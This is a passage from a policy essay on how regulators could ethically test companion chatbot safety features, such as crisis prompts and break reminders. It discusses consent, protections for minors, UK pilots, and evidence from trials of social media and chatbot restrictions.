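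*A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Sarah Gilbert, Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias, calls the Zurich study unethical but defends open platform experiments that serve the public. A trial of two honest break reminders would involve none of the Zurich study's deception. But a regulator that tested disclosures by having a companion chatbot claim to be human would be deceiving people much as the Zurich researchers did, and those people would be more attached to whoever they thought they were talking to.

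### Whether people object to experiments or to what is in them

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) argues that outcries like these partly reflect a general dislike of experiments. People accept either of two policies for everyone but object to a randomized comparison of them, a pattern the paper calls the A/B effect.

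In their first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, some that the director put up posters of them in every room, and some that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges averaged 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment averaged 2.74.

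Across 16 studies with 5,873 people, Meyer and colleagues found that people objected more to an experiment than to the policies it compared in eight of the nine topics they tested, though the effect was usually smaller outside medicine. In a scenario about retirement savings, 19% objected to each policy and 37% to the experiment. Health workers reacted much as the public did. In four of the studies, the researchers coded people's explanations and found that 18% of those who had read about an experiment complained about a lack of consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who had read about a policy, although the policies were also imposed without asking anyone.

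*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offered a simpler explanation for the study's results, which is that people object to an experiment when they dislike one of the policies being tested. Suppose 20% of people dislike an hourly notice because it nags, and a different 20% dislike a three-hourly notice because it comes too rarely. Then 40% will object to a trial comparing them, even if nobody minds experiments. The paper compared the rating of each experiment with an estimate of how people would rate whichever policy they liked less. In the seven scenarios it reanalysed, the averages were almost identical, at 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policy.

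They also thought the hospital scenario was unfair to the experiment, because only the people who read about the experiment learned that the director knew of two ways to save lives and was giving each patient just one. In *Critical condition*, the same researchers had found that people accepted corporate experiments if they accepted every policy in them, even when the experiments involved deception or lacked consent. In Esade's interview *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn applied this to Facebook, saying that users disliked having sad posts pushed into their feeds and would have objected even more if Facebook had done it to everyone.

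Meyer's team answered with five new studies in which 1,955 people each rated both policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, report that in four of the five, people rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. Overall, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy. This is good evidence that some people do dislike experiments as such, though 37% ranked the experiment best of the three options.

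Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis ran a replication and concluded that the effect was neither general nor robust, according to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that this conclusion went far beyond the replication's findings, because the long descriptions in the new studies may have tired participants out.

For a regulator, the choices people make in real decisions matter more. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans how a programme should encourage poorer households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% said an experiment was the morally best option. In a separate group, whose votes could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of 75 welfare officials and charity staff. People can apparently have moral doubts about an experiment and still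 think it is worth running.

Surveys of the general public are also encouraging. Dur, Non and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, surveyed 2,114 Dutch voters and found majority support for experiments on five of six policies, though about a third worried about consent and about a third about unequal treatment. In a German survey, 75% favoured testing education reforms on a small scale first, and Fischer, Grewenig and colleagues (2023), in *The E-Word*, found that using the word "experiment" made no difference to that support.

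None of these studies asked about suicidal people. A trial that withheld a helpline would probably cause outrage under either explanation of the A/B effect, because people would object to the control arm itself. A trial comparing two break reminders would probably cause little outrage. Before any trial, a regulator could ask chatbot users whether they would accept each version if everyone got it. This would identify unpopular arms, but it wouldn't show whether a trial is ethical, since a majority may accept a risk that falls on a small group of isolated users.

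### When a trial can go ahead without consent

Consent is easy to obtain for a trial on a mock service, and the Dutch helpline also asked its trial participants for consent. It is harder on a live chatbot, because nobody should have to read a consent form between writing "I want to kill myself" and seeing a phone number. The form would also reveal the trial's purpose to both arms, and those who read it through and agreed would probably be calmer than the rest. Meyer and colleagues add that people who dislike experiments are less likely to volunteer and more likely to drop out, so the remaining participants may be unusually keen to cooperate.

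American research rules allow an ethics board to waive consent if the trial meets several conditions:

- The risk is minimal, meaning no greater than in daily life or a routine examination.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver, or without identifiable data if they plan to use any.
- The waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Participants get relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

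A trial comparing two dismissible break reminders would probably qualify as minimal risk. A trial comparing two crisis prompts might too, because both arms get a reasonable response, but a review board could fairly ask whose daily life the risk should be compared with. Suicidal people already face danger in daily life, and that doesn't justify exposing them to more risk in a trial.

Researchers sometimes avoid the question of consent by never seeing individual data. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* reports a trial of vaccination messages in six countries. A university approved the trial without requiring participants' consent because Meta gave the researchers only totals. Using totals protects people's privacy, but it doesn't make the trial itself safer. Withholding crisis prompts from thousands of chatbot users would be just as dangerous for them if the regulator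 saw only totals. Hospitals sometimes treat minor changes to usual care as quality improvement rather than research, according to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*. A regulator should not rely on that label either, because it doesn't change the risk to users.

A better approach is to test the message under a waiver of consent and ask for consent only to the follow-up. The regulator could test two reasonable prompts, count clicks and helpline contacts in each arm, and then ask some users in each arm to agree to a survey or a link to their health records. Refusals would weaken only the follow-up results. For longer trials of breaks or disclosures, a company could ask all its users, on an ordinary day, whether they would join tests of safety features over the next year. It would assign only those who agreed, without telling them which test they were in or when.

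People left out of that decision should at least be able to learn about it. The company and the regulator could announce before the trial that some safety messages will vary, then publish the details once it ends. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends telling participants afterwards if advance notice would spoil an experiment, especially one that could seem manipulative. For crisis prompts, a personal message telling a user they were in the control group could be cruel, particularly if it reached a bereaved family. A public notice and a page where users can look up their own assignment would be gentler.

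Users should also be able to opt out of a trial, but they must not lose the safety feature by doing so. They should get the standard version, and analysts should exclude their data from after they opt out. A one-click opt-out before assignment biases the comparison least, because no one can leave in response to the version they were assigned.

### Minors and health data

Most of the new laws mainly concern minors, so trials that exclude minors would leave those laws largely untested on the people they protect. American rules for federally funded research on children normally require a parent's permission, and the child's own agreement if the child is old enough to give it. An ethics board can waive parental permission if requiring it would not reasonably protect the child, as in research on neglected or abused children.

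Asking parents for permission can harm a child. If a company emails parents to ask whether their son may join a trial of crisis prompts, they learn that he uses a companion chatbot and may guess why he was selected. In one American survey, most young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody about it. A cautious regulator would test a feature on adults first, then ask an ethics board to approve a trial with minors in which every arm has a protection that experts support. It could ask all parents with linked accounts for permission in advance, so that the request reveals nothing about a particular child's conversations.

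A flag from a crisis detector is health data, or close to it, even if the user never mentions a diagnosis. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version give health information extra protection. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this protection can cover data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. A company or regulator then needs a specific legal ground to use the flag, such as explicit consent or a law permitting research in the public interest. Washington State's health privacy law also covers health information that software infers from other data.

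The regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the conversations with the company. An auditor could check the software, and the regulator could receive counts for each trial arm. If clinicians need to read a sample of conversations, the plan must include steps for them to follow when they find someone in immediate danger. A clinician who reads a conversation three weeks later is probably too late to help, so the trial should never replace the company's ordinary emergency procedures.

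### Research rules in the United States, Britain and the EU

The main American rules, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. They exempt projects that study public benefit or service programmes if a federal agency runs, funds or approves the project and lists it publicly before it starts. An agency could use this exemption to test different letters about a government pension without seeking consent or a full ethics review.

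The exemption probably doesn't cover a trial of a commercial companion chatbot, because the chatbot is not a public benefit programme. But many regulators would not need the exemption. The FTC does not appear to have adopted the Common Rule, and the rule usually doesn't cover a state attorney general using state money. A trial of crisis prompts could therefore face less outside scrutiny than a university's survey about them, unless the regulator volunteers for more scrutiny or works with a university that requires it.

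In Britain, the law requires ethics review for medicines trials and some other research, such as studies involving people who lack the mental capacity to consent. No general law requires it when a regulator changes the wording on a website. Government researchers follow professional guidance, and Ofgem promised an ethical review in each trial plan. A chatbot trial that recruited patients through the National Health Service would normally go to one of the health service's own ethics committees.

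EU countries also regulate medical trials closely and leave most other social research to national rules and institutions. The GDPR plays a larger role there, but it governs the use of data rather than what an experiment does to people, so a trial could follow every data rule and still have a badly chosen control arm.

### What a regulator's power adds to its duties

One argument is that a regulator needs less permission than a company does. If it may require a break reminder for all users without asking them, it should be allowed to require one for half of them. Meyer and colleagues similarly argue that randomly assigning people to one of two acceptable policies takes away no more autonomy than imposing either one on everyone.

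The case for letting a regulator test two versions without asking every user is persuasive when it could lawfully impose either one on everyone. But that doesn't justify every trial. A law is public and applies to everyone alike, so people can see it and argue against it. In a trial, the state treats similar people differently to learn something, often without telling them. The company and its users may have no choice about taking part. People who dislike one company's A/B tests can move to another app, but they couldn't avoid an industry-wide trial that way. The GDPR's preamble also warns that consent given to a public authority is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power. The regulator's coercive power therefore raises its duty of care, even if it doesn't create a duty to ask every user.

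The duty may be a legal one in Europe. Human rights law can require a public authority to act if it knows that a particular person's life is at real and immediate risk. Courts have applied this requirement to prisoners and psychiatric patients. It might also cover a regulator that receives crisis flags, which is another reason not to collect them with names attached.

A regulator should also promise not to use trial data against participants. If users think the government will read their chats or send the police to their homes, they will stop confiding in the chatbot, and perhaps in anyone else.

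### Vulnerable participants

Citizens Advice, a charity with a legal role representing British energy customers, raised several of these problems before Ofgem's first large trials. In its *Response to the statutory consultation on the introduction of SLC 32A* (2016), it asked for each trial plan to describe possible harm to vulnerable customers and explain whether to include them. It noted that a supplier may not know who is vulnerable, especially if the cause is temporary, such as a bereavement, and wanted plans to include a way for researchers to identify these people.

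It also warned that if trials mostly left out vulnerable customers, Ofgem might not learn which messages worked for them. A trial of crisis prompts avoids this problem because only vulnerable people qualify. In a trial of break reminders or disclosures, the regulator has to look for them. A company could identify some from what it already knows, such as age, very long hours of use and earlier crisis flags, and the regulator could then have them monitored more closely instead of removing them from the trial. Searching everyone's conversations for signs of loneliness would find more vulnerable users, but it would considerably invade people's privacy.

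Citizens Advice expected some customers to ask it for help without knowing that they were in a trial, so it wanted advance notice. Helplines and children's charities need the same notice of chatbot trials. A counsellor who is told "the app told me to ring" should know that the app is testing a new message and where to report a problem.

### Review, stopping and compensation

The reviewers need the power to reject a trial, which the committee in Zurich lacked. They should also be independent of the regulator, which may already have campaigned for the feature. A suitable committee would include suicide-prevention clinicians, a statistician, and people who have used a chatbot during a crisis. Citizens Advice also wanted an independent body to handle the data and outside groups to be able to examine the results.

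A separate safety group should see the results by arm while the trial runs. It can't wait for the usual standard of proof before acting on a serious harm. Suppose ten participants attempt suicide in a trial with arms of equal size. If the feature makes no difference, the attempts will split 9 to 1 or more unevenly about 2% of the time, and 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. A scientist would not normally call an 8 to 2 split significant, but most people would want the trial to pause if the eight were in the arm with the new feature. The group should agree in advance on which results would pause the trial. A false alarm wastes some time and data but does participants little harm if everyone goes back to the standard version.

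The group will only find out about attempts that someone reports, so it also needs faster warning signs. These could include complaints, users leaving straight after a prompt, and opt-outs, which Citizens Advice thought would help researchers track people's reactions.

When the trial ends, everyone should get the better version promptly. Citizens Advice asked Ofgem to consider whether either arm might get a "worse service" and whether to compensate those customers afterwards. An energy regulator can do this fairly easily, by sending the control group the letter it missed or reimbursing a lost saving, but nobody can give chatbot users back three months of lost sleep or a missed chance to call a helpline.

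Serious injuries are harder to deal with, because a trial shows how many people a feature harmed but not which ones. If 15 people in one arm harm themselves and 8 in the other, the feature may have caused about seven cases, but nobody can say which seven. A court that required each person to prove the feature caused their injury would probably award nothing to any of them. A fund that paid everyone seriously injured in the worse arm, without requiring proof, would be fairer, though it would compensate some people the feature did not harm. The regulator should pay for the fund if it ordered the trial, because the company had no choice.

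## From trial results to rules

Participants in a trial accept some risk and inconvenience, which is hard to justify if nobody uses the result. In June 2026, British ministers announced a ban on social media for under-16s while researchers were still interviewing families who had tried such restrictions in a government pilot. A month later, ministers announced mandatory breaks for under-18s who use chatbots, although no published trial seems to have tested breaks in a chatbot. The announcement came in *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's response to a public consultation.

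Even a finished trial may change little. American cities that had tested new letters and emails adopted them only about a quarter of the time, and good results made adoption little more likely.

### Britain's pilot and the decisions around it

On 25 March 2026, the UK government announced a "first of its kind trial" in the homes of 300 teenagers (*Children and parents to pilot social media bans, time limits and curfews*, 2026). For six weeks, one group would lose access to selected social media apps, a second would have a one-hour daily cap, a third would have a curfew from 9pm to 7am, and a control group would carry on as usual. Officials and a panel of academics would consider the results alongside the consultation responses.

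| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2–31 May 2026 | Families try the restrictions |
| 26 May | The consultation closes |
| 15 June | Ministers announce the ban for under-16s |
| Late June | Researchers finish the follow-up interviews |
| 14 July | The pilot report comes out |
| 15 July | Ministers announce chatbot breaks, and default curfews on social media for 16- and 17-year-olds |

*Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), Savanta's report on the pilot it ran, shows that 75 of the 307 follow-up interviews took place on or after the day ministers announced the ban. Ministers may have seen early findings, since DSIT published a Savanta report on children's wellbeing online with the June decision. But DSIT emphasizes public demand in its summary of that decision, especially the support for a ban from nine in ten parents who responded to the consultation. Parents chose whether to respond,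 so that figure may not represent parents in general.

### What the pilot found

The pilot lasted a month, which was shorter than the government had announced, and the daily cap was 15 minutes for each app instead of the announced hour. Of the 309 families, 231 tried a restriction and 78 were in the control group.

Families in all three restricted groups reported better sleep, mood and concentration, and more time together, but many teenagers also felt cut off from their friends. Families found the curfew easiest to enforce, and those who had it reported better sleep most consistently. However, it left daytime use largely unchanged, and some teenagers used their apps more before 9pm. Removing the apps helped concentration more than the other restrictions did, but it also disrupted friendships more.

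Full compliance among the teenagers was 43% with the 15-minute limit (32 of 75), 65% with the curfew (53 of 81) and 70% with the apps removed (51 of 73). Savanta explained all four options to each family and put it in the group it felt most comfortable with, so the families who gave up the apps were probably the ones most willing to do so. The figures therefore don't show that teenagers find a complete ban easier to follow than a daily limit. Some families also switched to a different restriction later.

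The control group has the same problem, because its families preferred to change nothing. The pilot month included a school holiday and good weather, which may have improved everyone's mood. Savanta also relied on what families said, without checking their phones, and paid a £20 bonus for completing the study.

Savanta says it did not design the study to establish causal effects. The study was better suited to finding practical problems. Teenagers got around the limits with laptops and old phones, some parents accidentally locked the whole phone, and some restrictions blocked apps that teenagers used for revision. A small study like this would be a sensible first step for chatbot breaks too, because it could show what teenagers do when a break begins.

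Savanta could have assigned the same families at random for little extra money, though some would probably have refused or dropped out. But with about 77 families in each group, the pilot could have reliably detected only very large effects, such as a rise from 50% to 72% in the share of teenagers sleeping well.

### How ministers used the evidence

DSIT relied on the pilot mainly for its decision on curfews. Social media companies will have to block 16- and 17-year-olds from midnight to 6am by default, but these users will be able to turn the curfew off. The pilot instead tested a longer curfew that parents imposed on teenagers as young as 13. DSIT also wrote that the curfews "gave participants more time to sleep", which is a stronger claim than the pilot can support.

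DSIT cited an Ofcom experiment as evidence that teenagers would leave the curfew on. In the experiment, 95% of participants on a mock social media platform kept their default settings. DSIT acknowledged that people may behave differently on a real platform. A teenager whose curfew blocks a midnight conversation with friends has a much stronger reason to change the setting than a participant in the experiment did.

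The evidence for chatbot breaks is weaker. DSIT reports that 59% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who responded wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. In the full consultation, 80% of respondents saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. DSIT also quotes the Royal College of Psychiatrists on the risks of systems that seem emotionally responsive. This is evidence that people are worried, perhaps rightly, but it doesn't show that a break makes a child less attached to a chatbot.

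DSIT planned to settle the length and frequency of the breaks with experts, including a panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner. It promised further regulations within a year. The *Fact sheet* (2026) from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), updated in September, still listed mandatory breaks among the planned measures.

Ministers have moved faster on the ban than on chatbot breaks. According to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), they laid regulations for the ban before Parliament on 8 December that would apply from 26 May 2027. They also opened a consultation that day, running until 26 January, on illegal content produced by chatbots (DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026)). They do not appear to have laid any regulations on chatbot breaks by 8 December, so there may still be time to test different breaks before choosing one.

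### The Bradford trial

Researchers were already preparing a much stronger study of social media limits when ministers announced the ban. *The IRL Trial* (Lewer and Orben, 2026) sets out a registered plan to recruit about 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 secondary schools in Bradford. ("IRL" stands for "in real life".) Pupils in both arms install the same phone app. In one arm, the app limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it from 9pm to 7am, while in the control arm it only records use. The main outcome is self-reported anxiety after six weeks, measured with a standard questionnaire.

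In this cluster-randomized trial, the researchers will randomly assign whole year groups instead of individual pupils, and each school will have at least one year group in each arm. Savanta noticed in the pilot that restricted teenagers were often the only ones among their friends with a limit. Assigning whole year groups deals with this problem because nobody under the limit will miss a group chat that all their classmates can see.

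Assigning whole year groups makes the result less precise, because pupils in the same year group tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between their anxiety scores is only 0.02, 4,500 pupils in 30 to 36 year groups would provide about as much information as 1,200 pupils assigned individually, which is still far more than the pilot. Pupils will also know whether their app restricts them, which could affect how they describe their anxiety.

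The researchers had not begun recruiting when they registered the trial on 9 July. They planned to enrol pupils from 7 September 2026 to the end of March 2027 and to finish on 31 May 2027, five days after the ban is due to start. The results will therefore almost certainly come too late to influence the original decision. They could still inform a review, though the trial tests a daily limit and a curfew, which are milder than a ban. A similar trial would be harder to run once the ban starts, because companies could no longer lawfully give the control arm ordinary accounts.

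### Whether governments adopt what they have tested

When a trial does finish in time, the government may still ignore the results. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2022), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 trials that American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office. Most tested a letter or email, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid fine. The researchers spent a year asking 67 city departments whether they had used the new version after the trial. The departments had done so after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%.

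This is a low figure for trials with so many advantages. The cities had volunteered, their staff had helped to design the messages, and legal and communications teams had usually dealt with objections beforehand. Staff also remembered the results; 14 of the 15 who mentioned them recalled them correctly.

| Feature of the trial | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| City already sent a similar message | 67% |
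| Message was new | 12% |
| Positive, statistically significant result | 30% |
| Positive result, not significant | 25% |
| Negative result | 25% |
| Effect in the largest third | 36% |
| Effect in the smallest third | 17% |
| Original staff member still worked for the city | 33% |
| Original staff member had left | 17% |

Only the difference in adoption between existing and new messages is clearly too large to be chance. With only 73 trials, the other comparisons are imprecise. A rough calculation suggests that a significant positive result could have raised adoption by as much as 26 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 15. Still, cities adopted messages with negative results almost as often as messages that clearly worked, which is discouraging. Results seem to have mattered more once a city had decided to adopt something. In five of the six cases where a city adopted a message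 from a trial of several versions, it picked the most effective one.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the large gap mainly to inertia. A city that already sends a letter every month only has to replace the text, while a city that created a letter for the trial has to find a reason, a budget and a person to send it again. Cost seems to explain little of the gap, because the gap was about as large for electronic messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Cities did not choose at random which trials would involve an existing message, but the gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city.

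For chatbots, this suggests starting with features that companies already have. A company with a crisis banner can change its wording in an afternoon, but it is much less likely to build and maintain a new break system because of a trial. A regulator can overcome this inertia by making the better version compulsory, but a statute can also delay changes. If the law says "every three hours" and a trial favours one hour, the requirement stays at three until legislators amend it. Legislators could instead let the regulator set the interval within a range.

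The regulator should also say before the trial what it will do with each result. For example, it could commit to requiring a break after one hour if that reduces the share of very long sessions by at least 1 percentage point more than a break after two hours does, without increasing distress. If the difference is smaller, it would choose the two-hour rule, which is less intrusive. Officials who later ignored the result would at least have to explain why.

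### Learning after the decision

A government that has already decided on a rule can still find out whether it works, usually by comparing people before and after the rule starts. The health charity Wellcome is funding ten projects on the British restrictions with £9.3 million. EconoTimes' *Wellcome Funds 10 Projects to Assess UK Social Media Limits for Children* (2026) reports that the projects are expected to involve more than 300,000 young people and compare their mental health before and after the restrictions start. According to LSHTM's *Donated social media data will be used to evaluate UK's proposed restrictions* (2026), one project will use social media data that young people donate, so it will not depend only on their memories.

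Before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret even when they are very large. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a transcript of evidence to the House of Lords, the chair cites an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after new duties on companies began. Without a control arm, nobody can tell whether the duties had no effect or prevented a rise in exposure.

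In a **randomized phase-in**, groups get random start dates, and those that start later serve as controls until then. The Behavioural Insights Team is using this design in English colleges to test guidance on using an AI assistant for lesson planning. In the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, half of the participating departments get the guidance in February 2027 and the rest get it after the trial ends in June.

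Britain could introduce chatbot breaks in the same way. The regulations could give a randomly chosen third of under-18s a ten-minute break after every hour from January, give another third the same break after every two hours, and leave the last third without breaks until July. Comparing the first two groups would show which interval works better, and comparing them with the third would show whether breaks work at all. The regulations would have to explicitly authorize treating users differently. Companies would also have to assign users to groups rather than let them choose, because teenagers would probably choose the latest start date.

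**Comparison at an age cut-off** needs no change to the rule. If a law applies only to people under 16, researchers can compare people just below and just above that age, as they would compare users on either side of a crisis detector's threshold. A sudden change in behaviour at the sixteenth birthday is evidence of the law's effect. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design.

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) used the method to study a ban that began in December 2025. The researchers surveyed 436 Australians aged 12 to 16 before the ban started and 408 of them about three months later. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. The share of 14- and 15-year-olds using social media every day fell from 78% to 69%, while it rose from 80% to 89%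 among those aged 16 and over.

The comparison at the cut-off was almost uninformative. It estimated a gap in daily use of about 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval running from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The estimate used only 49 people just under 16 and 38 just over it. Barnes and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a fall from 90% to 45%, which would have been an extraordinary success for any law. They acknowledge that the ban may have had a modest effect. Readers who see only "little evidence" of a reduction could easily miss that the study could rule out very few possible effects.

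Timing may also have hidden part of any effect. The method gives most weight to people closest to the cut-off, and those who had just turned 16 at the follow-up were 15 when the ban began. Some may have lost their accounts in December and not yet returned.

Once breaks apply to under-18s in Britain, a regulator could get a large enough sample from a chatbot company's logs by comparing many thousands of users in the months before and after they turn 18. It would need reliable ages, because a 17-year-old who dislikes breaks can claim to be 18. The result would also be weak evidence about 13-year-olds, who may respond quite differently. Barnes and colleagues argue that randomizing a national age limit is neither feasible nor appropriate. That may be right for a ban on accounts, but it is a much weaker objection to varying the length of a chatbot break.

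**A sunset clause** makes a rule expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This forces someone to ask for evidence, though the clause produces none itself. Without one, a rule that has no effect can remain in force because nobody has a reason to repeal it. DSIT has instead promised to monitor its measures and use existing powers to change them if necessary, which leaves the timing to ministers.

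An expiry date also has risks. Ofgem's power to order trials lapsed because nobody extended it, and a company that dislikes a rule could try to delay the evaluation until the rule expires. Legislators could reduce the risk of delay by requiring companies to provide data from the first day. For break reminders, expiry after three years seems reasonable. For crisis prompts, a compulsory review would be safer, because the requirement to show a helpline would stay in force even if Parliament missed a deadline.

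### The case for acting first

Ministers have a reasonable argument for acting before trial results are in. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in a UK government press release, "We will not wait to take the action families need". Children use chatbots now, and a good trial can take years to plan, run and publish. By then the product may have changed and the children in the trial may have grown up. Waiting also leaves the decision with companies, which were not required to run a trial before releasing companion chatbots to teenagers.

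Some effects also appear only when a rule covers everyone. The teenagers in Savanta's pilot felt left out partly because their friends were still online, and many families thought a universal rule would be fairer and easier to enforce. A small trial could make a national ban look worse than it would be. This argument is good for social media but weaker for companion chatbots, because a teenager taking a break from a private chat doesn't miss much if a friend keeps chatting. A trial on individual users should therefore predict the effect of a national rule on breaks fairly well.

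The argument about delay is also weaker for breaks than for a ban. DSIT gave itself a year to write further regulations, and an eight-week trial would fit within that time if a company cooperated. If no company did, a phase-in would still let the government act on schedule for most users.

The benefit lost to a phase-in is easy to estimate. Suppose breaks help, the rule lasts five years, and half of users wait six months. The average user then loses three months of benefit out of 60, or 5%. If comparing the two groups leads to a version that works 10% better for the remaining 54 months, each user gains the equivalent of 5.4 months. An improvement of about 6% or more would make up for the delay. If breaks did nothing or upset isolated children, the government would find out after six months instead of five years.

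The calculation depends on the lost benefit being small and recoverable, as it probably is with breaks but not with crisis prompts.
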